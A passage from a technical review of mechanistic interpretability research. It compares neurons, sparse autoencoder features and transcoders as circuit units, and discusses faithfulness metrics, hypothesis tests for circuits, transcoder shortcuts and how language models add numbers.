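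The neurons are also not always easy to name. An automatic system labeled the neurons in a 500-node circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". Some labels make sense, such as one for a neuron that is active on plural nouns in several languages. But the labels of high-scoring neurons at the subject also mention chemical production and the word "Times". Either these labels don't capture what the neurons do, or the neurons respond to several unrelated things.

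Arora and colleagues then turned to the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, using the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Tracing returned 257 neurons. From these the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups that match those in Haiku's graph:

| Group | Neurons | Example of a description |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
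| Dallas | 2 | Various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | – |
| Say a capital | 4 | "is" when the text refers to state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

Multiplying each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group, changed Llama's most likely answer for every group except "State". For instance, suppressing the two Texas neurons made Llama output the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

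The two accounts are strikingly similar, even though they come from different models and different kinds of unit. But the researchers already knew the six groups from Haiku when they chose the 23 neurons, and the diagram leaves out the other 234. The experiment is good evidence that neurons can carry the intermediate step, but weaker evidence that someone could have discovered that step from neurons alone.

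### The Goodfire studies

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped write *Zoom In*, which described a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article, he now thinks this neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

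Cammarata attributes much of the remaining confusion to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding during training to patterns related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the passages that most strongly activate the finished neuron might take them for a random mixture.

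The essay reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model whose neurons can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive activations. Cammarata calls the two signs a neuron's poles. About 90% of the poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started had counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, though it studied an older model with different tools. He warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations the audit includes and what counts as a single job.

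Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed in November with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which reports more systematic tests of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of the model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. In each layer and at each token, the team kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, by 2.9%.

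The team also traced what activates each neuron and which later components use its output, and grouped its activations into modes according to these connections. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. The team tested these descriptions by giving another model only the description.

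| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulate the neuron's strong activations, token by token | Repairs 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron |
| Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activation than any in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

The 73% means, for example, that if ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and a perfect simulation would undo 0.008 of this, the description is good enough to undo about 0.006. This result is the most useful of the three for circuit research because it concerns activity that the model depends on. The 95% comes from an easier test, since random text rarely mentions the neuron's subject.

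### What the critics found

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replied to the sparsity result by testing whether it holds in other models. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token if loss could rise by the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed still rose with model size in every family of ordinary (non-mixture-of-experts) models.

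| Family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's figure of 7.8% also leaves out one expert that processes every token, whose neurons the team never ablated. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same loss. The router may also account for some of the apparent order. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons seem to respond to few distinct tokens partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. Nobody has yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested.

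Other critics accept that many neurons may be readable but doubt that this changes much. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the overall picture, and Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the methods work on those labs' unpublished architectures, though some of the work probably carries over.

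Hilton's objection matters most for circuits. Even if 90% of neurons have a single function, a circuit also includes the connections between neurons, and one behaviour may involve hundreds of them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. These neurons tend to represent ideas related to the fact, so the circuit can be interpreted but contains many neurons.

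Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, also suggest why neurons have seemed worse units of analysis than they are. Most descriptions cover when a neuron is active but not what it adds to the residual stream. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These two cases look unrelated if the description covers only when the neuron is active. In their sample, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

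*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests whether interpretations of neurons are good enough to use. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons generally beat keyword search but did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods did.

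### Why Anthropic's comparison favoured transcoders

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic compared neurons with cross-layer transcoders, and the transcoders performed better. This result does not contradict the later studies, because Ameisen and colleagues chose neurons differently, keeping those whose activation was above a threshold. Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by attribution, and they point out that the Anthropic team did not report testing its own gradient-based tracing on neurons.

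Selecting neurons by activation can give very different results from selecting them by their effect on the output. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 5, but each unit of activation changes the logit difference by only 0.01. Another has an activation of 0.5, and each unit changes the logit difference by 1. Their contributions are 0.05 and 0.5. An activation threshold of 1 keeps the first neuron and drops the second, although the second contributes ten times as much.

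The goals also differed. Ameisen and colleagues wanted a small set of active units that could replace the MLP layers on any text, while Arora and colleagues wanted the few units behind one behaviour. Neurons are at a disadvantage for the first goal because more of them are needed. Goodfire's test kept 320 expert neurons in every layer at each token, whereas Haiku's cross-layer transcoder averages 235 active features per token across all its layers. But the transcoder leaves reconstruction errors, which neurons do not.

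How neurons compare with learned features may also depend on the model. Arora and colleagues suggest that the gated MLPs in most current models, which multiply two sets of hidden values together, may have made neurons sparser. If so, comparisons on GPT-2 or Pythia, which lack these gates, make neurons look worse than they would in newer models. Arora and colleagues also compared neurons only with SAE features, so their results don't show how neurons would do against a cross-layer transcoder under the same attribution method.

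### Sparse weights and parameter decomposition

Some researchers avoid the choice between neurons and features by training a model that is easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. At the same loss, circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

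One of these circuits determines whether a string in Python code ends with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. A person can check every connection. But sparse models need far more compute than dense models to reach the same ability, and the team had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The circuits also reveal little about how existing models like Haiku work.

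Parameter decomposition works on an existing model but divides up its weights instead of its activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction, v, and writes another, u. The pieces are trained to add up to the original matrix, and so that the model can do without most of them on any one input. Neurons are a special case in which each neuron gives one piece of the down projection, where v picks out the neuron's entry of h and u is the direction the neuron writes. The method can therefore find neurons if they are the right units, or something else if they are not.

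*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) cites a result from VPD, a parameter decomposition method from Goodfire, which found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there are neurons. If the neurons were in superposition, one would expect more. Linsefors still expects superposition in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression, but thinks having it everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, neurons could serve as the circuit nodes for MLPs, but researchers would still need learned directions to explain what attention heads read from the residual stream.

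### A comparison on equal terms

To decide between units, researchers would have to test them on one model with the same prompts and attribution method. Llama-3.2-1B would be convenient because it is small and already has cross-layer transcoders. The test should compare neurons, SAE features, and features from per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, with random directions as a control. Researchers should ablate everything outside each circuit in the same way, including the error nodes, which can make a poor dictionary look good if left intact.

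The researchers would then plot faithfulness and completeness against the number of nodes, and separately against the number of edges. They would also repeat the tests with dictionaries trained from several random seeds. Arora and colleagues have done part of this for neurons and SAE features.

Circuit size alone, however, cannot show whether features are better units than neurons. Suppose a circuit of 50 features and a circuit of 250 neurons are equally faithful. One way to compare them is to give someone only the labels and connections and have them predict what the model will do on new prompts when a given node is ablated. If the features allow better predictions, they are worth training a dictionary for. Otherwise, the shorter list saves only reading time, which matters less now that language models can do the reading. Until someone runs such a test, neurons are the better starting point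 for the MLPs of any model that has no dictionary, since they require no extra training and leave no reconstruction error.

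## Whether a circuit describes what the model does

When researchers say that a circuit explains a behaviour, they may mean that it gives the same output as the model, that its nodes affect the model's output, or that it computes the output in the same steps as the model. The third claim is called mechanistic faithfulness. Faithfulness scores test the first claim and patching tests the second, so a circuit can do well on both and still misdescribe how the model works.

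Méloux and colleagues give a small example of parallel circuits in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. A model has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the model outputs 1 if either node is 1. The table shows the model's output and the predictions of three possible circuits, with any node outside the circuit set to zero.

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
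|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The circuit with only A gives the right output for both inputs, so it is perfectly faithful. A also affects the output, since setting it to 1 when X is 0 changes the model's answer. But "the model copies A" is a wrong description, because the model combines two nodes. Choosing the smallest faithful circuit does not help, because the correct circuit is larger than the two wrong ones, which are the same size. Setting A and B separately identifies the correct circuit, but in a language model nobody knows in advance which interventions to try.

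### How the ablation method changes the score

How well a circuit matches the model's output depends on how researchers measure the match. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. Among other differences, the studies varied in whether they ablated nodes or edges, what values they substituted, and whether they ablated at every token or only at particular ones.

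Miller and colleagues then rescored the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole nodes at particular token positions, replacing them with averages, and reported a score of 87%. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores, while ablating at every token position gave lower ones. Using values from other prompts instead of averages also lowered the scores, although this difference was not statistically significant for edges. Some combinations scored above 100%, and others scored below zero, which means that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which ablates edges at particular positions, had a median well above 100%.

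The circuit's score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging first gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives their circuit a substantially higher score.

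The faithfulness score can also exceed 1, so it can't always be read as a percentage. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70M and 0.07 for one in Gemma. The Pythia circuit leaves out components that normally reduce the model's performance, like the heads that make the right answer less likely in the IOI task.

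Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method partly defines the task. They show this with Tracr models, small transformers compiled from a program instead of trained, so the correct circuit should be known. One of these models computes the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. An edge from the input to an attention head carries only the tokens' positions. Replacing the edge's value with its value from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same, so the edge seems unnecessary. But the edge seems essential when its value is set to zero, because this removes the position information.

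Conmy and colleagues used the edges needed under zero ablation as the correct answer, but their search algorithms replaced activations with values from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both, and adapted two of the algorithms to score edges, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly. Some of the apparent errors in automated searches may therefore come from using different criteria for what the circuit should include. Two circuits can only be compared fairly under the same ablation method, and a score like 87% means little unless that method is described.

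### Formal tests of the circuit hypothesis

A score also needs a standard to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria into three strict statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the model as the model is to outscore the circuit. The test allows anything from 40% to 60%.
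- **Independence:** once the circuit is ablated, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

The tests covered two circuits built into Tracr models and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. One of those four, the docstring circuit, completes Python documentation.

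| Test | Two Tracr circuits | Induction | Docstring | Greater-than | IOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The greater-than and IOI circuits, the only two here from GPT-2 small, fail every test. They are also among the circuits researchers most often use to judge search algorithms. About half the edges of the greater-than circuit can be removed without reducing its faithfulness, which supports the suspicion that many of the edges ACDC missed were superfluous. About 20% of the IOI circuit's edges can likewise be removed.

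The equivalence test is very strict, however. A circuit whose logit difference was always 0.01 below the model's would fail because it would score lower in every comparison, yet most researchers would call it an excellent circuit. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that Shi and colleagues found no evidence of a difference, and they did not study how often these tests miss a real one.

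They also compared the circuits with random ones, which is an easier test. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so their scores are not due to chance.

For both tasks, substituting values from corrupted prompts only in the circuit reduced performance more than substituting them throughout the model. This did not happen with zero ablation. A large drop in performance after ablating a circuit may therefore come partly from mixing incompatible values from the original and corrupted prompts, so it is weak evidence that the circuit contains the whole mechanism.

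### Many explanations of one small network

Researchers can count how many circuits pass the usual tests only in a network small enough to check them all. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested each possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly.

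They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's value is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if values above 0.5 count as "on", and AND if only values above 1.5 do. Both readings fit the neuron's activity, but they lead to different accounts of the later neurons. The 85 circuits averaged about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

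The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that might implement them. They copied neuron values from a run on one input into a run on another, made the matching change in the algorithm, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Although this test is causal, 159 placements passed it perfectly, including some for each algorithm. Interventions singled out one explanation for nodes A and B, but they do not always do so.

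As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

These counts probably overstate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, which rule out few explanations, whereas a circuit for a language model has to fit the model's behaviour on many prompts. But researchers usually test circuits on narrow templates, which rule out fewer explanations than more varied prompts would. The problem also appeared in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

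Someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not mind having several explanations, provided they lead to the same predictions in the cases that matter. The choice between them becomes important when their predictions differ for the same change to the model.

### Testing against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state in advance which behaviour they want to explain, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. They would also report how uncertain the result is and test it against alternatives such as a random network.

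For the comparison with random networks, they calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. If none of 20 random networks matches it, p is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

Méloux and colleagues demonstrated the test on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, classified film reviews as positive or negative much more accurately than chance. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For identifying parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers beat those on the random copies, since much of this information is already in the words themselves.

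The test is less informative for circuits when every weight is random, because a random network cannot do the IOI task and so has no behaviour for a circuit to explain. Méloux and colleagues also suggest randomising only one block of the model, or using a copy from partway through training. An IOI circuit that scored just as well after its supposedly essential block was randomised would be suspect.

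A significance test cannot settle a tie like the one between nodes A and B, because both circuits would beat a random network. In such cases, the researchers recommend reporting every explanation that fits. They do not ask this of exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses.

### When a transcoder takes a shortcut

A circuit made of heads or neurons at least uses the model's own weights, whereas a transcoder has separate weights and can introduce steps that the model does not take. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that matching the model's outputs tests behaviour, so two mechanisms that always give the same output will both pass.

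Researchers sometimes conclude more from this test than it supports. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that one type of circuit was absent from a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Because the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time, the researchers concluded that poor transcoders could not explain the absence. But transcoders can match a model's output and still leave out intermediate steps.

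A toy network published in February 2026 shows how this can happen. Its creators set the weights by hand, so they knew every step. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and decides whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer detects the differences:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

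If a and c are 1 while b and d are −1, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1. If c and d are equal instead, then g, h and i are all 0.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on this network. It reconstructed both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity, it used no features in the second layer. It had turned the computation into a lookup table. Four of its first-layer features each activated on one of the four input combinations that make the answer true, and wrote the values for both layers at once.

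The sparsity penalty explains why. For the inputs above, a faithful CLT needs three active features, for e, g and i. Under the simple penalty, each adds λ, for a total of 3λ. A single lookup feature writes the same three values, but its penalty depends on the combined length of its decoder directions, √(1² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 1.73, so it adds only 1.73λ. Under the tanh penalty that Anthropic uses, a single feature can never add more than λ, however many layers it writes to.

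Setting e to 0 after the first layer reveals the difference. The network then computes i = ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, but in the CLT's version i stays at 1 because the lookup feature has already written it. Per-layer transcoders recovered both steps because their first-layer features could not write to the second layer's output.

Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2025 that per-layer transcoders can take shortcuts too. Their toy network computes the absolute value of each input separately. When one combination of inputs appeared repeatedly in the training data, the transcoder learned a feature for the whole combination, which gave the right output through a step that the network doesn't have.

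A small change to the input can expose this kind of shortcut, because a memorised answer responds differently from a calculated one. A layer's Jacobian is a matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured how closely the Jacobians of six Gemma 3 transcoders matched those of the MLP layers they imitate. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than selected neurons did, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Almost all of the match came from transcoder features that closely resemble single neurons.

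### Possible shortcuts in language models

The study that introduced the Boolean network also looked for signs of the same problem in GPT-2 small. In the CLT for that model, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the direct contribution to the most likely next token came from CLT features in the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders it was spread across the model.

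One would expect this whether CLTs skip steps or work as intended. Counting features cannot show whether a CLT has removed repetition or a real step.

A more specific disagreement arose when the researchers traced how Gemma predicts "sell" in the MIT License, a standard text that permits people to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" software. With per-layer transcoders, they found some features that promoted forms of "sell" and others that responded to lists of present-tense verbs. The prediction looked like pure memorisation with the CLT, where they could find no counterpart to the verb-list features.

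These features were not specific to the licence. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts that contained such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them made Gemma predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers invented. This is good evidence that Gemma can use the features, and therefore that the CLT left something out. It does not show that the rest of the per-layer account is right, since nobody knows the true circuit.

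The lookup-like features in Goodfire's CLT for the greater-than task may be another sign of unfaithfulness. One of the more influential features worked against the task, promoting small years when the year in the prompt was below 27. But Goodfire measured the effect of each feature in isolation, and other features may compensate for this one.

Researchers could reduce the incentive to skip steps by penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to. In the Boolean example, the penalty for the lookup feature would then be at least as large as the penalty for separate features in the two layers. Researchers could also restrict features to writing only to the next few layers. Neither change has been tested properly. In one informal attempt on Qwen 3, separate penalties made little difference to how active features were spread across layers.

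### Perturbation tests

When there is no known circuit to check against, researchers can make the same change to the original model and the replacement model and compare the results. Ameisen and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness by how closely these results agree. They compare the local replacement model to the tangent of a curve, which matches the curve at one point but may move away from it on either side. Researchers can therefore test faithfulness only by comparing how the two models respond to changes.

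They first tested whether the graphs predict which features affect which others. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured how much the later features changed in the original model. The rank correlation between these changes and the graph's influence scores was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs of features identically. Influence scores were also better than activation or direct edges at predicting how much an ablation would change the model's output.

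The rank correlation of 0.72 is encouraging, but it doesn't test whether a graph gets the size or direction of effects right. A graph that made every effect ten times too large would score just as well. Direction is not tested because influence scores have no sign and the researchers compared them with the absolute size of each change. A graph could therefore show one feature activating another that it actually suppresses, and its score would not drop.

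A second experiment tested the local replacement model as a whole. The researchers changed a feature in both this model and the original, then compared how the activations in later layers shifted. One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity between the two shifts was about 0.8. At that similarity, even scaling the predicted shift to the best possible length leaves about 36% of the true shift's squared length unexplained. The measured error, without such scaling, was about 40%.

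Over later layers, the direction of the shifts became gradually less accurate, and their size could become very inaccurate, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect this is because the local replacement model does not recalculate the normalisation divisors. Larger CLTs reconstruct activations better, but they were no better at predicting the direction of the shifts, and the largest were slightly worse. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results. Their errors were smaller after one layer, but then accumulated slightly faster in the largest transcoders.

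The researchers also froze attention in both models, so the test did not measure effects that pass through changes in where heads attend. The true gap between the models is therefore probably larger.

### How strict the interventions were

Ameisen and colleagues reply that an attribution graph provides hypotheses, which researchers must then test on the original model. This defence is reasonable, because a graph that is wrong in many places can still suggest a true mechanism, and the original model's answer does not depend on the transcoder being right. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas features with California ones, Claude 3.5 Haiku itself answered "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the same point in favour of these experiments.

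However, some of the interventions were almost certain to succeed. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, which activates C, which promotes a token. With attention frozen, inhibiting A almost always reduces B, because the edge from A to B was calculated from the same fixed weights that carry the intervention's effect. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and say the real test is whether C and the token also change.

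Another weakness is that researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values before the output changed, although these features are never negative in normal use. When the model completed an acronym with "DAG", inhibiting the feature for a middle letter A had only a minor effect at a strength of −1, but a clear one at −5. Part of the reason may be that this group contained only one feature, while others contained several. But if researchers can increase the strength until the output changes, a success shows that the feature's direction can affect the output, and is little evidence of how much the feature contributes at its normal strength.

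The Texas experiment is stricter than most because it changed an intermediate step and produced a specific new answer. But CLT features write to many later layers, so the California features may have carried some of the information about Sacramento.

Under a stricter protocol, researchers would fix the intervention strength in advance, predict the size and direction of each effect, and make the same change to unrelated features as a control. They would then report how many predictions failed. When two methods give different graphs, the most useful intervention is one where the graphs predict different results, such as setting e to 0 in the Boolean network.

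## Whether a circuit holds beyond the prompts it was found on

An attribution graph covers a single prompt. In their joint report on replications of the method, Lindsey and colleagues call such graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not how it computes x + y for any x and y. Addition is the task on which researchers have made the most progress from tracing single prompts to describing a general algorithm.

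### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers

Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which the model completes with 95. In the graph, the calculation splits into parallel paths. In the path for the last digits, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for adding the two, which promotes sums ending in 5. Another path handles rough size and leads to features for a sum near 92, and a third works at a precision in between. Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" are enough to pick out 95.

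The researchers call features like the one for 6 and 9 lookup table features, because each covers one combination of inputs. The model needs some such step between the two numbers and their sum. A feature's input is a sum of contributions, so write g(a) for the contribution of the first number and h(b) for that of the second. Then

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

If one feature were active whenever the answer is 5, both brackets on the left would be above its threshold, so at least one on the right would be too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, even though neither sum is 5.

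A graph for 36 + 59 contains only the table entries used for that sum. To see the rest, the researchers used their grids of each feature's activity across all 10,000 sums. Features for the sum appear as diagonal stripes, and features for last digits as regularly spaced dots. The researchers then selected the features that were active on at least ten sums and calculated the fixed connections between them. Across this whole set, as in the graph for 36 + 59, features for one number feed lookup features, which feed features for the sum. Almost no feature represented the full answer until the last layers.

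Interventions on 36 + 59 mostly confirmed that the paths are separate. Inhibiting the features for "ends in 6" suppressed the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. Inhibiting the rough-size features did the reverse. It is still unclear what the model does when a digit is missing. Keeping the original tens digit and adding the remaining last digit to itself would give 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But the same method would give 92 when "ends in 9" is inhibited, and Haiku answered 91.

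### The trigonometric account

Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that some models represent numbers along a helix, studied the same 10,000 sums in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They described the helix with nine functions of a number a: a itself, and

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The pair with period 10 tracks the last digit, while a itself tracks size.

One test of whether GPT-J uses this helical structure ran the model on one sum and replaced the residual stream at the first number with the helix version of a different number. This raised the logit of the new answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for copying in the real residual stream and 6.13 for a standard nine-dimensional summary of the stream. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so having nine adjustable functions does not by itself explain the result.

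In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices for the two numbers being added to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn this helix into an answer. The researchers propose that the model adds by rotating one helix by the other, like the hand of a clock.

In both accounts, the model works out last digits and size separately and combines them near the end. The middle step is a table in one account and a rotation in the other. Transcoders tend to split a circle into separate features, so we can't tell from Haiku's graph which of the two it uses. The helix is also an incomplete explanation. Ameisen and colleagues point out that some of Haiku's important features, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, have no periodic form. In GPT-J, the helix did worse than the standard summary on division, multiplication and a simple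 equation. The two studies also used different models, which may not add in the same way.

### Consistency and specificity

Researchers often average over many examples to get a circuit for a whole task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examine what such a circuit represents. They call it consistent if examples of the task mostly use the same units, and specific if it matters more for its own task than for others.

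The study covered five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and harder ARC science questions. For each task, the study scored every unit on 1,000 examples and kept the top 10% for each example as that example's circuit. The task circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these circuits.

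Consistency is the average share of a single-example circuit that belongs to the task circuit. Suppose the circuits for three examples are ABCD, ABCE and ABFG, where each letter is a unit, and the task circuit is ABC. Units from the task circuit make up 3/4, 3/4 and 2/4 of these circuits, so consistency is 67%. The specificity gap is how much more a task's accuracy falls when its own circuit is ablated than when another task's circuit is ablated, on average. If ablating the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 60 points, and ablating each of the other tasks' circuits lowers it by 35 points on average, the gap is 25 points.

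| Units | Attribution method | Median consistency | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent but barely specific to their tasks. Ablating a different task's circuit hurt performance about as much as ablating the task's own circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole MLP layers that probably do work any task requires. Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between the circuits for addition and science questions, so overlap alone is weak evidence that two tasks share an algorithm. Earlier researchers had taken overlap as a sign of a shared algorithm when they found that the circuits for IOI and a task about coloured objects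 share 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 Medium.

Changing the attribution method also altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLPs for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

Neuron circuits had the opposite problem. They were specific but shared few neurons across examples. The contrast remained when the researchers ablated units with averages instead of zeros. They did not test larger models or multi-step tasks.

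They repeated the experiment in Gemma-2-2B with features from SAEs on the residual stream. Feature circuits behaved much like neuron circuits. Their consistency averaged 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neuron circuits, but most of the difference came from addition. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the model's normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Feature circuits were about ten times smaller, averaging 226 units rather than 2,242. However, the researchers left the SAEs' error terms in place, and in one layer these accounted for more than half of the variance.

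The IOI result is the most worrying for anyone who averages circuits over a dataset. Ablating the 256 features that at least half of the examples shared left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top features reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. Averaging therefore dropped the features that select the name.

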